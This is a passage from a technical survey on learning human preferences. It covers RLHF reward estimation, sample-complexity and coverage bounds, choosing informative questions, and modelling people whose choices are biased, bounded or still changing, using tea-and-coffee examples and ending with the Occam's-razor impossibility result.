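| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 8.5 million |

Large gaps take more answers to estimate because nearly unanimous answers carry little information. In 1,000 answers, a person with a gap of 5 says "coffee" about 6.7 times, and a person with a gap of 4.9 says it about 7.4 times. For gaps of 1 and 0.9, the figures are 269 and 289, which are much easier to tell apart.

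Finding out which drink is better takes far fewer answers. With a gap of 1, the majority of 11 answers is right about 95 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 5, a single answer is right 99.3 per cent of the time. The size of the gap matters when the assistant must choose between a sure drink and a gamble.

### Many options at once

People won't answer thousands of questions to compare every pair of options, so most methods describe each option $a$ by a list of features $\phi(a)$ and assume that its reward is $\theta^\top\phi(a)$, where $\theta$ contains one weight for each feature. For example, a drink's features might be whether it is sweet and whether it contains milk. The assistant can then learn something about all milky drinks from an answer about one.

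Developers use the same idea to train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A program learns a reward function from people's comparisons of responses, and the developers then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the features come from inside the language model, and that the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA supplies 4,096 of them. If the features are fixed, developers can find the weights by logistic regression on the differences between the compared responses' features.

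Let $x_i$ be the features of the option that the person chose in question $i$, minus the features of the option they rejected. The log-likelihood of all the answers is

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^\top x_i}}$$

and its second derivative in any direction $v$ is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,(v^\top x_i)^2$$

This is never positive, so the log-likelihood is concave. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and standard methods can get as close as required to the highest value in polynomial time. A learner that gives each of 50 household items its own weight can optimize those 50 weights instead of listing the $10^{50}$ candidate utility functions.

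However, the summit may not exist. If the person says "tea" every time, a larger gap always fits the answers better, so the estimate grows without bound. With a true gap of 5, this happens in about half of runs of 100 questions. Programs usually prevent it by limiting the weights or penalising large ones, but the limit or penalty then largely determines the estimate, as Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*. They derived a number of answers that is enough to make a unique summit very likely for any fixed list of questions that can identify the weights.

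Concavity can also fail if the person has two or more objectives and may answer "incomparable". Drago and colleagues proved that no model that treats such answers sensibly has a concave log-likelihood in the differences in utility. Roughly, a sensible model makes "incomparable" likely when one drink tastes better and the other is better for sleep, whichever drink is which, and less likely when the drinks are equal in both respects. The log-likelihood of that answer then has a dip between two high regions, which a concave function cannot have. Their bound on the learner's error includes a part that more data does not remove.

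### How the error shrinks

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved an error bound that much later work builds on. Let $d$ be the number of features, $L$ the greatest length of any feature list and $B$ a known limit on the length of $\theta$. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the $n$ questions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ differs from the true weights $\theta^*$ by at most

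$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is any positive number, and $\|v\|_M$ means $\sqrt{v^\top M v}$. (The lemma as printed has $LB$ in place of $2LB$, but its proof uses $2LB$.)

If $\lambda$ is small, the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The number of answers needed also grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The reward range has a much larger effect. In this bound, the number of answers is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is $p(1-p)$ at the largest reward gap the model allows and shrinks exponentially as that gap grows. In the calculation about tea and coffee, the number is proportional only to $1/(p(1-p))$. With a largest gap of 5, the first factor is 150 times the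 second.

Li and Xu's analysis is tighter because it uses the actual information in each question instead of assuming the worst case. They proved that the Fisher information sets a lower limit on the error of any method. With enough answers, maximum likelihood comes within constant and logarithmic factors of that limit. In earlier results, a single poorly covered direction could greatly increase the number of answers required. Li and Xu's requirement depends instead on an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to the uncertainty.

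These bounds apply only to rewards that are linear in known features. For nonlinear rewards, such as those from a neural network whose features also change during training, Zhu and colleagues could prove only a bound with a term that does not vanish as the amount of data grows. They left open whether a better bound exists.

### Coverage

The error bound measures mistakes only in the directions that the questions explored. If no question ever involved milk, a mistake about milk adds almost nothing to the left-hand side. The estimate can then predict the person's answers very well on average and still lead to a bad policy.

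Zhu and colleagues proved this with an example, which we retell in terms of tea. Suppose milk is worth −1 to the person and sugar is worth 0.1, so that sweet black tea is the best drink. The assistant asks thousands of questions about sugar in milky tea and a single question about milk. The person answers the milk question wrongly with probability 0.27. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives milk a positive value, and the assistant serves sweet milky tea, which is worth 1 less than the best drink. The expected loss is therefore about 0.27, and more questions about sugar don't reduce it.

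One remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest value it could plausibly have. The learner forms a confidence set $\Theta$ of all the weights within the error bound and picks the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[\theta^\top(\phi(s,\pi(s))-v)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $v$ is the feature list of some reference option. A reference is useful because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In the example, the reference is plain black tea. After one answer, the value of milk is still very uncertain, so milky drinks get a low score. The assistant serves sweet black tea once it is confident that sugar is an improvement. If it served plain tea until then, it would lose only 0.1.

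This resembles Lazzati and Metelli's method of planning for the worst feasible reward function. But a confidence set allows for noise, so one wrong answer does not rule out the true reward function.

The expected loss of the pessimistic policy is at most the error bound multiplied by

$$\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_s[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))-v]\big\|$$

which is small when the questions covered the features of the best policy $\pi^*$ well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the advantage over ordinary estimates. Without pessimism, the data must cover every policy that the learner might choose, because a rarely tested option can look best by luck. With pessimism, they only need to cover one good policy. Zhu and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that, when coverage is good, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant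 factor in the worst case. The drawback is that a pessimistic assistant may never serve milk to someone who loves it, if its questions hardly mentioned milk.

Confidence sets are hard to compute for neural networks. In practice, developers often penalise a chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour, and Zhu and colleagues see their result as a reason to do so. If this penalty is part of the objective, separate pessimism may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that a learner can then act directly on its estimate and reach a loss of $\varepsilon$ with a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, if the data have good coverage. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' lower bound of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons because the two results measure loss against different objectives.

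### Choosing the questions

If the assistant can still ask questions, it can improve its coverage directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two options $a$ and $b$ for which

$$\|\phi(a)-\phi(b)\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

is largest, meaning that past questions say least about the difference between them. After a long run of questions about sugar, the next question would be about milk.

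This rule does not account for how predictable the answer is. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses one that does, from the statistics of experimental design. A D-optimal design chooses the questions that maximise the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. The matrix weights each question by $p(1-p)$, so the rule favours questions that explore something new and have an uncertain answer.

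For sugar and milk, the D-optimal split of 1,000 questions is 500 about each. The standard error for sugar is then 0.090, up from 0.063 when 999 of the questions are about sugar. The standard error for milk is 0.10, so the assistant is almost certain to learn that the person dislikes it. Because $p$ depends on the unknown weights, the learner has to use its current estimate of them. Li and Xu warn that these large-sample formulas may be unreliable in short surveys.

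With well-chosen questions, the assistant also needs fewer comparisons to measure large gaps. Suppose tea is worth 5 more than water, and a third drink is halfway between them. The assistant can measure the two gaps of 2.5 and add them. Estimating the full gap to within 0.1 then takes about 22,000 comparisons instead of 58,000. For a gap of 10, using three evenly spaced drinks in between reduces the number of comparisons from 8.5 million to about 88,000.

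*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to training language models. Many methods compare a model's new responses with the original model's. Once the new responses almost always win, the comparisons no longer show which new response is best. For methods that gather feedback during training, previous bounds on the amount needed therefore grew exponentially with the reward range $R$.

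Chen and colleagues' algorithm trains against a fixed opponent, makes the result the new opponent, and repeats this about $R$ times. They proved that it reaches a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ with a number of comparisons proportional to $d\,R^7/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the true reward function is in the learner's class and that preference probabilities are linear in known features, though an extension relaxes the linearity assumption.

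The new bound is mainly an improvement for very large ranges, because $R^7$ is larger than $e^R$ until $R$ reaches about 21. The practical gains were also small. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, with another model as judge, the algorithm's responses won 73.3 per cent of comparisons on new prompts, compared with 72.4 and 73.0 per cent for the two older methods that Chen and colleagues tested.

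### Several imperfect sources

In practice, feedback may come from several people and programs, none of which judges exactly as the ideal person would. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that, in each of $K$ episodes, gets one answer from each of $M$ sources on whether its behaviour is preferred to that of a fixed reference policy. A source's probability of preferring the learner's behaviour may differ from the ideal one, but for each source these differences add up to at most $\omega$, the deviation budget, over all the episodes. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference, added up over the episodes.

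Apart from logarithms and factors for the complexity of the problem, their algorithm has regret of at most

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

if it knows how its actions affect the world. They also proved that in the worst case every algorithm has regret of at least about the larger of $\sqrt{K/M}$ and $\omega$. More sources average out random noise and reduce the first term, but they do not reduce the second.

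A simple example explains the second term. Suppose one of two actions beats the reference with probability $\tfrac12+\omega/K$, the other beats it with probability $\tfrac12$, and every source answers by tossing a fair coin. The sources stay within their budget because each answer's probability differs from the ideal by at most $\omega/K$. The answers contain no information about which action is better, so the learner can only guess, and its expected regret is about $\omega/2$.

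With 10,000 episodes and four sources, $\sqrt{K/M}$ is 50. If we ignore constants, systematic errors become the main problem once they average half a percentage point per answer. With 100 sources, the threshold falls to a tenth of a percentage point. If the average deviation does not shrink as $K$ grows, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will shrink.

Simply pooling the answers can be much worse. Shi and colleagues constructed a case where a standard method that treats every answer as unbiased has regret of about $\omega\sqrt K$, up to a maximum of $K$. With 10,000 episodes, four sources and a budget of 50, that is about 5,000 instead of 100. The standard method's confidence set allows for random noise but not for bias, so it can exclude the truth. Shi and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons for which its estimates were very uncertain.

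The algorithm needs an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance, and its guarantee fails if the true value is higher. If the algorithm must also learn how its actions affect the world, its regret includes another term that grows as $\sqrt K$. More sources do not shrink this term, because a hundred people judging the same evening's behaviour still give the assistant only one observation of what happened.

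A judge who always reverses the ideal person's preferences would quickly use up any small budget, because they deviate by 0.46 on every question about tea and coffee. Hosseini and colleagues' method can still learn from this judge because it assumes that each judge's trust value is fixed, whereas Shi and colleagues allow the errors to follow any pattern within the budget.

### Inconsistent groups and hidden states

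Yang, Chen and Sanghavi, in *PRISM*, do without an ideal person altogether. Their learner repeatedly picks $k$ items out of $n$, such as three drinks out of 50 for an office kitchen, and receives a separate reward for each item. An item's reward may depend on what else is on offer, and the preferences behind the rewards may contradict each other or go round in a circle. The main requirement is a form of monotonicity that many common models of choice satisfy. A simple algorithm that favours promising but uncertain items then finds the best set, with regret after $T$ rounds of at most about

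$$k^2\sqrt{nT\log T}$$

On any one problem, the regret eventually grows only as $k^3 n\log T$, within a factor of $k^3$ of the lower bound. The learner can therefore choose well for a group even when no single reward function describes what the group wants.

The person may also have moods or intentions that the assistant cannot see. Someone who asks for "the usual" may want coffee when tired and tea when alert. If the assistant looks only at the request, it cannot represent this difference, however many comparisons it collects. It could use the history of the interaction to estimate the probability that the person is tired, and average the rewards accordingly. But then it also has to learn a model of how tiredness changes and how it shows.

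Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, proved that the error in the estimated reward has three sources. The first is sampling error, which vanishes as the number of comparisons grows. The second comes from the inexact model of the hidden state and remains until that model improves. The third is a bias from the penalty that stabilises the estimate when coverage is poor.

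Errors in the estimated probabilities could build up over time, since each estimate depends on the last. Zolnouri and Cayci proved that they stay bounded, on average, if

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Here $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between any two hidden states in the probabilities of what comes next, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the corresponding overlap in the probabilities of what the assistant observes. An overlap of 1 means the probabilities are identical. The long-run error is then at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error that the inexact model can add in one step. For example, if $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.5 and $\kappa_P$ is 0.7, $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the multiplier is 4.

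With $\kappa_\Phi$ at 0.5, the condition requires $\kappa_P$ to be above 0.6, so the hidden state must lose most of its dependence on the past at every step. This might hold for a passing mood, but it would not hold for a lasting trait. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an assistant might still learn about someone with lasting hidden traits, though without this guarantee.

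## What can be learned from a person who is still learning or has limited time to think?

The Bradley–Terry and Boltzmann models treat a person's mistakes as random noise around fixed values, but many mistakes are systematic. People give in to temptation, act on false beliefs, stop thinking too early and choose before they know what they like. Collecting more answers does not average these mistakes out, so a value learner has to include them in its model of how the person acts (its planner).

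### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) started this line of work in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* with a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A learner that treats mistakes as noise will conclude that this person wants to smoke.

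Their simulated people discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward $d$ steps away by $1+kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. Suppose $k$ is 1, a doughnut is worth 4 and lunch at a café is worth 8. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps further along the same street. At the start, the doughnut counts for $4/4 = 1$ and the lunch for $8/6 = 1.33$, so the person sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 4 and the lunch for only $8/3 = 2.67$, so they go in.

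A naive person does not foresee this change of mind. A sophisticated person does, and might take a back street that reaches the café in six steps, because the lunch then counts for $8/7 = 1.14$ and still beats the doughnut. Both choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,0}(a)}$, where $\alpha$ measures their reliability and

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}(a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}(a')\big]$$

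Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take there. The naive person predicts $a'$ using a delay of $d+1$, valuing outcomes as they do at the start. The sophisticated person predicts it using a delay of zero, valuing outcomes as they will on arrival.

The program applies Bayes' rule to every combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience, reliability and type on a grid. In one test, a walker ate at the doughnut shop in two episodes and took a detour to the café in a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, whereas a version that did not model temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent chose the café, which could easily be due to chance.

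A larger experiment supports the approach better. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people a single walk by someone who had gone to the café on two earlier walks. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. But the walker was imaginary and had no true preferences to recover, so these experiments show only that the program's inferences about people roughly match those other people make.

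If the detour passes a closed noodle shop, the walker may instead have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was shut. When 40 people without background information explained the detour in their own words, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program can compare such explanations because it considers only a few kinds of planner. If any planner is possible, behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

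### A budget of thought

Someone may walk to the better of two exits in an easy maze but choose the worse one in a maze where the better route is harder to find, even if that route is just as short. A Boltzmann model predicts the same choice in both mazes because its probabilities depend on how good each option is, not on how hard that is to work out.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead model a person as running a search that stops after $b$ steps. The learner infers the reward function $R$ and a probability distribution over budgets together:

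$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b P(b \mid \text{person})\;\pi_b(a \mid s; R)$$

where $\pi_b$ gives the choice probabilities after $b$ steps of search. Each step builds on the one before, so a single run to the largest budget also supplies the predictions for all the smaller ones.

In a test with simulated walkers whose budgets ranged from 1 to 20, this method predicted 44 per cent of their moves in new positions, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the inferred rewards, which a value learner most needs to get right.

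The method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves in human chess games, compared with 43.8 per cent for an earlier method. The inferred budgets rose with the players' ratings and with the time they had, so the budgets seem to measure something real. But chess players all want to win, and Jacob and colleagues estimated the value of positions before they fitted the budgets. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can infer what someone wants.

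Limited thinking can make a person easier to model, since the learner has less thinking to simulate. According to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), exact inference over $G$ possible goals takes on the order of $G \times B \times T$ operations if the person spends at most $B$ operations on planning at each of $T$ steps. With 20 goals, 50 steps and at most 100 planning operations per step, that is about 100,000 operations.

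People also forget. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated people who had to look at an object in one room and then walk to the matching exit. At each step, a person lost each memory of the object with probability $\theta$. Those with moderate forgetting looked at the object for longer, those with worse forgetting went back to check, and those with no memory guessed.

A program given the reward and these walks estimated $\theta$ well. Its average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps, though early on it could confuse a rate of 0.4 with one of 0.6. With these estimates, an assistant learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind forgetful people of what they had seen, and tell people with almost no memory where to go.

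*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), the newest test on people, lets planning depth vary with the situation while the reward stays the same. In two simulated road tasks, its method matched participants' behaviour in new episodes more closely than standard inverse reinforcement learning did, and the inferred depths correlated with separate psychological measures. The method needed 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time.

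On the motorway task, the shifts in inferred depth were only weakly reproducible (0.17 to 0.28) across training runs with different random starting points. Closer imitation also doesn't establish that the inferred reward is more accurate, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards. Better-chosen tasks might help. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) offers a way to pick the environments that reveal most about a person's planning limits.

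### Limited attention

A person may choose almost at random because two options are equally good, or because the difference is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents both cases with

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,\big(R(A)-R(B)\big)$$

where $\beta_{AB}$ measures the attention that this comparison gets and $\eta_{AB}$ is a bias, such as a habit of picking the first option. The Bradley–Terry model assumes no bias and the same attention everywhere. Without those assumptions, a choice frequency reveals only the whole right-hand side, so the learner can't tell a small gap from a large one that the person hardly noticed.

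Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose tea, coffee and water are worth 2, 1 and 0, and there is no bias:

| Pair | Gap in value | Attention | Chance of picking the better drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Tea and water | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Coffee and water | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The person usually picks the better drink in every pair. But if the assistant asks about each pair 100 times, tea wins about 120 of its 200 comparisons and coffee wins about 128. When every option appears in the same number of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by total wins, so it wrongly puts coffee first. Asking the same questions more times does not correct the error.

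Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes comparing pairs of chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. No single set of scores could account for about 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds, whereas sampling noise alone was expected to produce 2.5 per cent (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could explain the excess, but so could pooling voters who want different things.

Response times may help separate close options from obscure ones. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was nearer to a target angle, the average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single answer revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but the response time revealed a little. The task had known right answers, which makes the measurement clean, but judging angles differs from deciding what one wants.

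### Helping someone who is still learning

A person who has never tried a drink cannot know how much they like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant that helps such a person. In each round, the person suggests an option, the assistant chooses that option or a different one, and the person experiences the reward. The assistant sees the suggestions but never the rewards.

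If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally makes mistakes, the assistant can serve whatever they have suggested most often. Its total expected regret then stays finite however long it runs. This rule can fail if the person is still learning. Suppose they know how much they like coffee. They would like a new tea more, but the first cup is badly made, so they start suggesting coffee. The assistant serves coffee, and neither ever learns that the person would prefer the tea.

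Chan and colleagues proved that an assistant can avoid this trap if the person most often suggests the option with the best average so far. The assistant keeps serving every option, but less and less often, and otherwise follows the person's most frequent suggestion. The average regret then falls to zero.

They also found that a worse learner can be easier to help. Suppose each cup is either good or bad, and the person repeats their last drink after a good cup and suggests a different one after a bad cup. On their own, they never stop switching away from the best drink, so their regret grows in proportion to time. But the assistant can infer from each suggestion whether the last cup was good, so it can learn as if it had tasted the drink itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

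The assistant needs a good model of how the person learns. One simulated person chose the option with the best average so far in 90 per cent of cases and a random option otherwise. An assistant trained for this person raised their total reward by 2.13 over 50 rounds, while one trained for a person who already knew their own preferences lowered it by 3.95. The simulated people were all simple programs, and real people may learn quite differently.

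### Watching someone learn

Chan and colleagues measured how well the person and assistant did together, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how much an observer who cannot intervene can learn about the rewards. In each round $t$, the person takes an action $a_t$ and sees its reward $R^*(a_t)$. The observer sees only the actions, and uses those from before round $t$ to form an estimate $R_t$ of the rewards. In tasks with several states, the observer estimates the value of each action in each state, including the rewards that can follow.

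They consider two models of the person. A no-regret person has a total regret of at most $f(T)$ after $T$ rounds, where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. A converging Boltzmann-rational person has their own estimate $\hat R_t$ of the rewards and takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R_t(a)}$. Their estimate improves so that

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \max_a \big|\hat R_t(a) - R^*(a)\big| \le f(T)$$

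where $f(T)$ grows no faster than some power of $T$ below 1.

There are three measures of the observer's error, each added up over the rounds:

- **Best action:** the reward lost by taking the action that looks best under $R_t$.
- **Boltzmann policy:** the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the choices that $R_t$ implies to those that $R^*$ implies.
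- **Rewards:** the largest error in the estimated reward of any action.

A good guarantee keeps the total growing more slowly than $T$. The results are the same for one state and for several:

| Error measure | No-regret person | Converging Boltzmann-rational person |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Proved | Conjectured |
| Boltzmann policy | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Rewards | Impossible | Proved |

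The positive result for a no-regret person has a short proof. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The observer guesses any action $b$ in the first round, and after that predicts that the person's last action is best, giving it a reward of 1 and everything else 0. If $a^*$ is the best action, the observer's total loss is

$$\big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(b)\big) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_{t-1})\big) \le 1 + f(T)$$

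The first term is at most 1. The sum is the person's own regret over the first $T-1$ rounds, which is at most $f(T)$. The observer copies the person one round late, so it does almost as well as they do without learning anything else about their values.

An example shows why the observer may be unable to learn more. Suppose someone always takes the first of two options. They have zero regret if the rewards are (1, 0), and also if they are (1, 0.9). The observer sees the same actions in both cases. Whatever it estimates for the second option in a given round, its errors under the two reward functions add up to at least 0.9. Over $T$ rounds, the two total errors add up to at least $0.9T$, so at least one of them is $0.45T$ or more.

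The same example rules out a guarantee for the Boltzmann policy. With $\beta = 1$, the policy should choose the second option with probability 0.27 under the first reward function and 0.48 under the second, and no single prediction can be close to both.

A Boltzmann-rational person keeps trying every option, so the observer can work out how much the options differ in value from how often the person chooses each one, just as it could for someone with settled preferences. Early choices reflect the person's misjudgements, but these matter less as the record grows. If the person's total error grows as $\sqrt T$, then with high probability the observer's grows as about $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The bound is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest option, so it becomes weak if the person hardly ever chooses some option.

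This result is partial progress towards the conjectures in the table. If every estimated reward is within $e$ of the truth, acting on the estimates loses at most $2e$ and the KL divergence is at most $2\beta e$. So with one state, these two errors also grow more slowly than $T$ once the person has tried every action. The conjecture for one state is stronger, because it would bound the KL divergence by about $\beta\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,T}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, with no penalty for rare actions.

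Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for rewards ignores errors made before the person has tried every action, which could take a long time if there are many actions. They also acknowledge that knowing only the best action may not be useful, particularly if the environment changes. They leave open what happens when rewards are random.

Their most basic reservation is that Boltzmann rationality is a poor model of limited thought. To choose with exactly these probabilities, a person would have to know the exact value of every action and then err at random. Someone who cannot look ten moves ahead makes mistakes because they don't know those values, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

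### Why mistakes help

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) measure how much an observer can learn from someone's experiments. They prove that if a person tries a worse option $n$ times on average, no method can guarantee an error below $1/\sqrt n$, up to a constant factor, in estimating that option's reward. The same limit applies even if the observer sees the reward from every try. For two common learning strategies, they also give methods that come within a logarithmic factor of this limit using only the person's actions.

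One of these strategies is to try all the remaining options in turn and drop any that has clearly fallen behind. The person sets the standard for "clearly" in advance, so the moment they drop an option reveals how far behind it was. If they plan to drink $T$ cups in total and drop coffee after $n$ cups of it, the estimated gap between coffee and the best drink is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

With $T = 10{,}000$, dropping coffee after 295 cups implies a gap of 0.5, and after 147 cups a gap of 0.71. The observer has to know which strategy the person is using, but it can still compare the gaps if it doesn't know how strict the person's standard is.

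Mistakes help in this way only if they depend on the size of the gap. Suppose someone tries drinks at random for about $T^{2/3}$ cups and then always chooses the one with the best average. Their average regret falls to zero, but they try coffee equally often whether it is slightly or much worse than tea, so the observer learns which drink they prefer but not by how much.

Even biases can be informative. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which modelling a person's systematic irrationality gave better reward estimates than observing a perfectly rational person.

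### Inferring values from regret alone

Economists have used the no-regret assumption to estimate what real bidders want. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos assumed only that advertisers bidding for clicks learn to bid with low regret, and looked for every combination of value and regret that fits an advertiser's bids.

Suppose an advertiser gets 6 clicks an hour for $6, and a higher bid would have brought 10 clicks for $20. If a click is worth $v$ dollars, the advertiser's hourly regret is $4v - 14$ compared with the higher bid and $6 - 6v$ compared with not bidding. An advertiser with no regret must therefore value a click at between $1 and $3.50. If the regret could be as high as $2 an hour, the range widens to between $0.67 and $4.

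Smaller regret narrows the range, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains for the general case. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, because the observer here knows how many clicks each rejected bid would have won and what they would have cost, and doesn't know only the value of a click. In the example with rewards (1, 0) and (1, 0.9), by contrast, the observer knows nothing about the option that the person never takes.

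*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies a similar idea to several imperfect demonstrators. Somebody has to supply a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method then keeps the reward functions that are consistent with every demonstrator's behaviour and limit. It can recover the rewards that would explain an ideal demonstrator if one of the real ones is close enough to ideal, or if together they cover enough of the possible behaviour.

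Tests with human players suggest that low regret is only a rough description of how people learn. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that Nisan and Noti used the method to estimate players' values in an experiment. The estimates were at least as accurate as those from standard economic models, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The players' actions only partly fitted the low-regret assumption, and a version of the method that allowed for departures from minimum regret did significantly better.

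## Can a preference for simple explanations separate what people want from how they err?

Each method for learning from fallible people starts with a short list of ways they might go wrong, such as temptation or a limited search. A more general value learner would need no list. It would infer both a person's reward function and their planner from their behaviour, guided only by Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that every reward function fits every possible behaviour, and that some useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

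### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning and tea every afternoon. The assistant has watched them for so long that it knows their whole policy $\pi$. It now looks for a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ that together produce this policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

In one plausible pair, the person values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0, but is too sleepy in the morning to choose and takes the coffee that a machine on a timer has already made.

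Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. The person's behaviour is therefore consistent with liking water best, or with hating all three drinks. We can also infer little about the planner from this behaviour, since it rules out only planners that cannot produce it under any reward function.

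Potential shaping also leaves many reward functions that fit, but there a second environment usually helps, because the learner knows how the person plans. Here the assistant can already predict every action in every situation, so further observation gives it nothing new. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour under a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

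and this has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case never settle what ought to be.

Not knowing the reward function would matter less if some policy were safe under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved about corrupted reward signals. Let $\sigma$ be the assistant's policy and $\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R)$ its regret if the true reward function is $R$, where every reward lies between −1 and 1. Then

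$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\sigma',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma',R)$$

so every policy risks at least half of the greatest possible regret.

This holds because the negative of every reward function is also a candidate. Let $\sigma'$ and $R$ be the policy and reward function with the greatest regret, $M$, and let $V_R(\sigma)$ be the total reward that $\sigma$ earns under $R$. If the assistant follows $\sigma$, it falls short of the best policy under $R$ by $V_R^* - V_R(\sigma)$. Under $-R$, it falls short by at least $V_R(\sigma) - V_R(\sigma')$, because it could have followed $\sigma'$ instead. These two losses add up to at least $V_R^* - V_R(\sigma') = M$, so one of them is at least $M/2$.

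For example, suppose the assistant serves either tea or coffee, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it always serves tea, it could lose 2 a day compared with serving the better drink. If it ignores the person and tosses a coin, it loses at most 1 a day on average, and no policy has a better guarantee. This is the worst case for a learner that cannot rule anything out. A learner with a sensible prior might do much better, but the difficulty is finding that prior.

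### Three useless explanations

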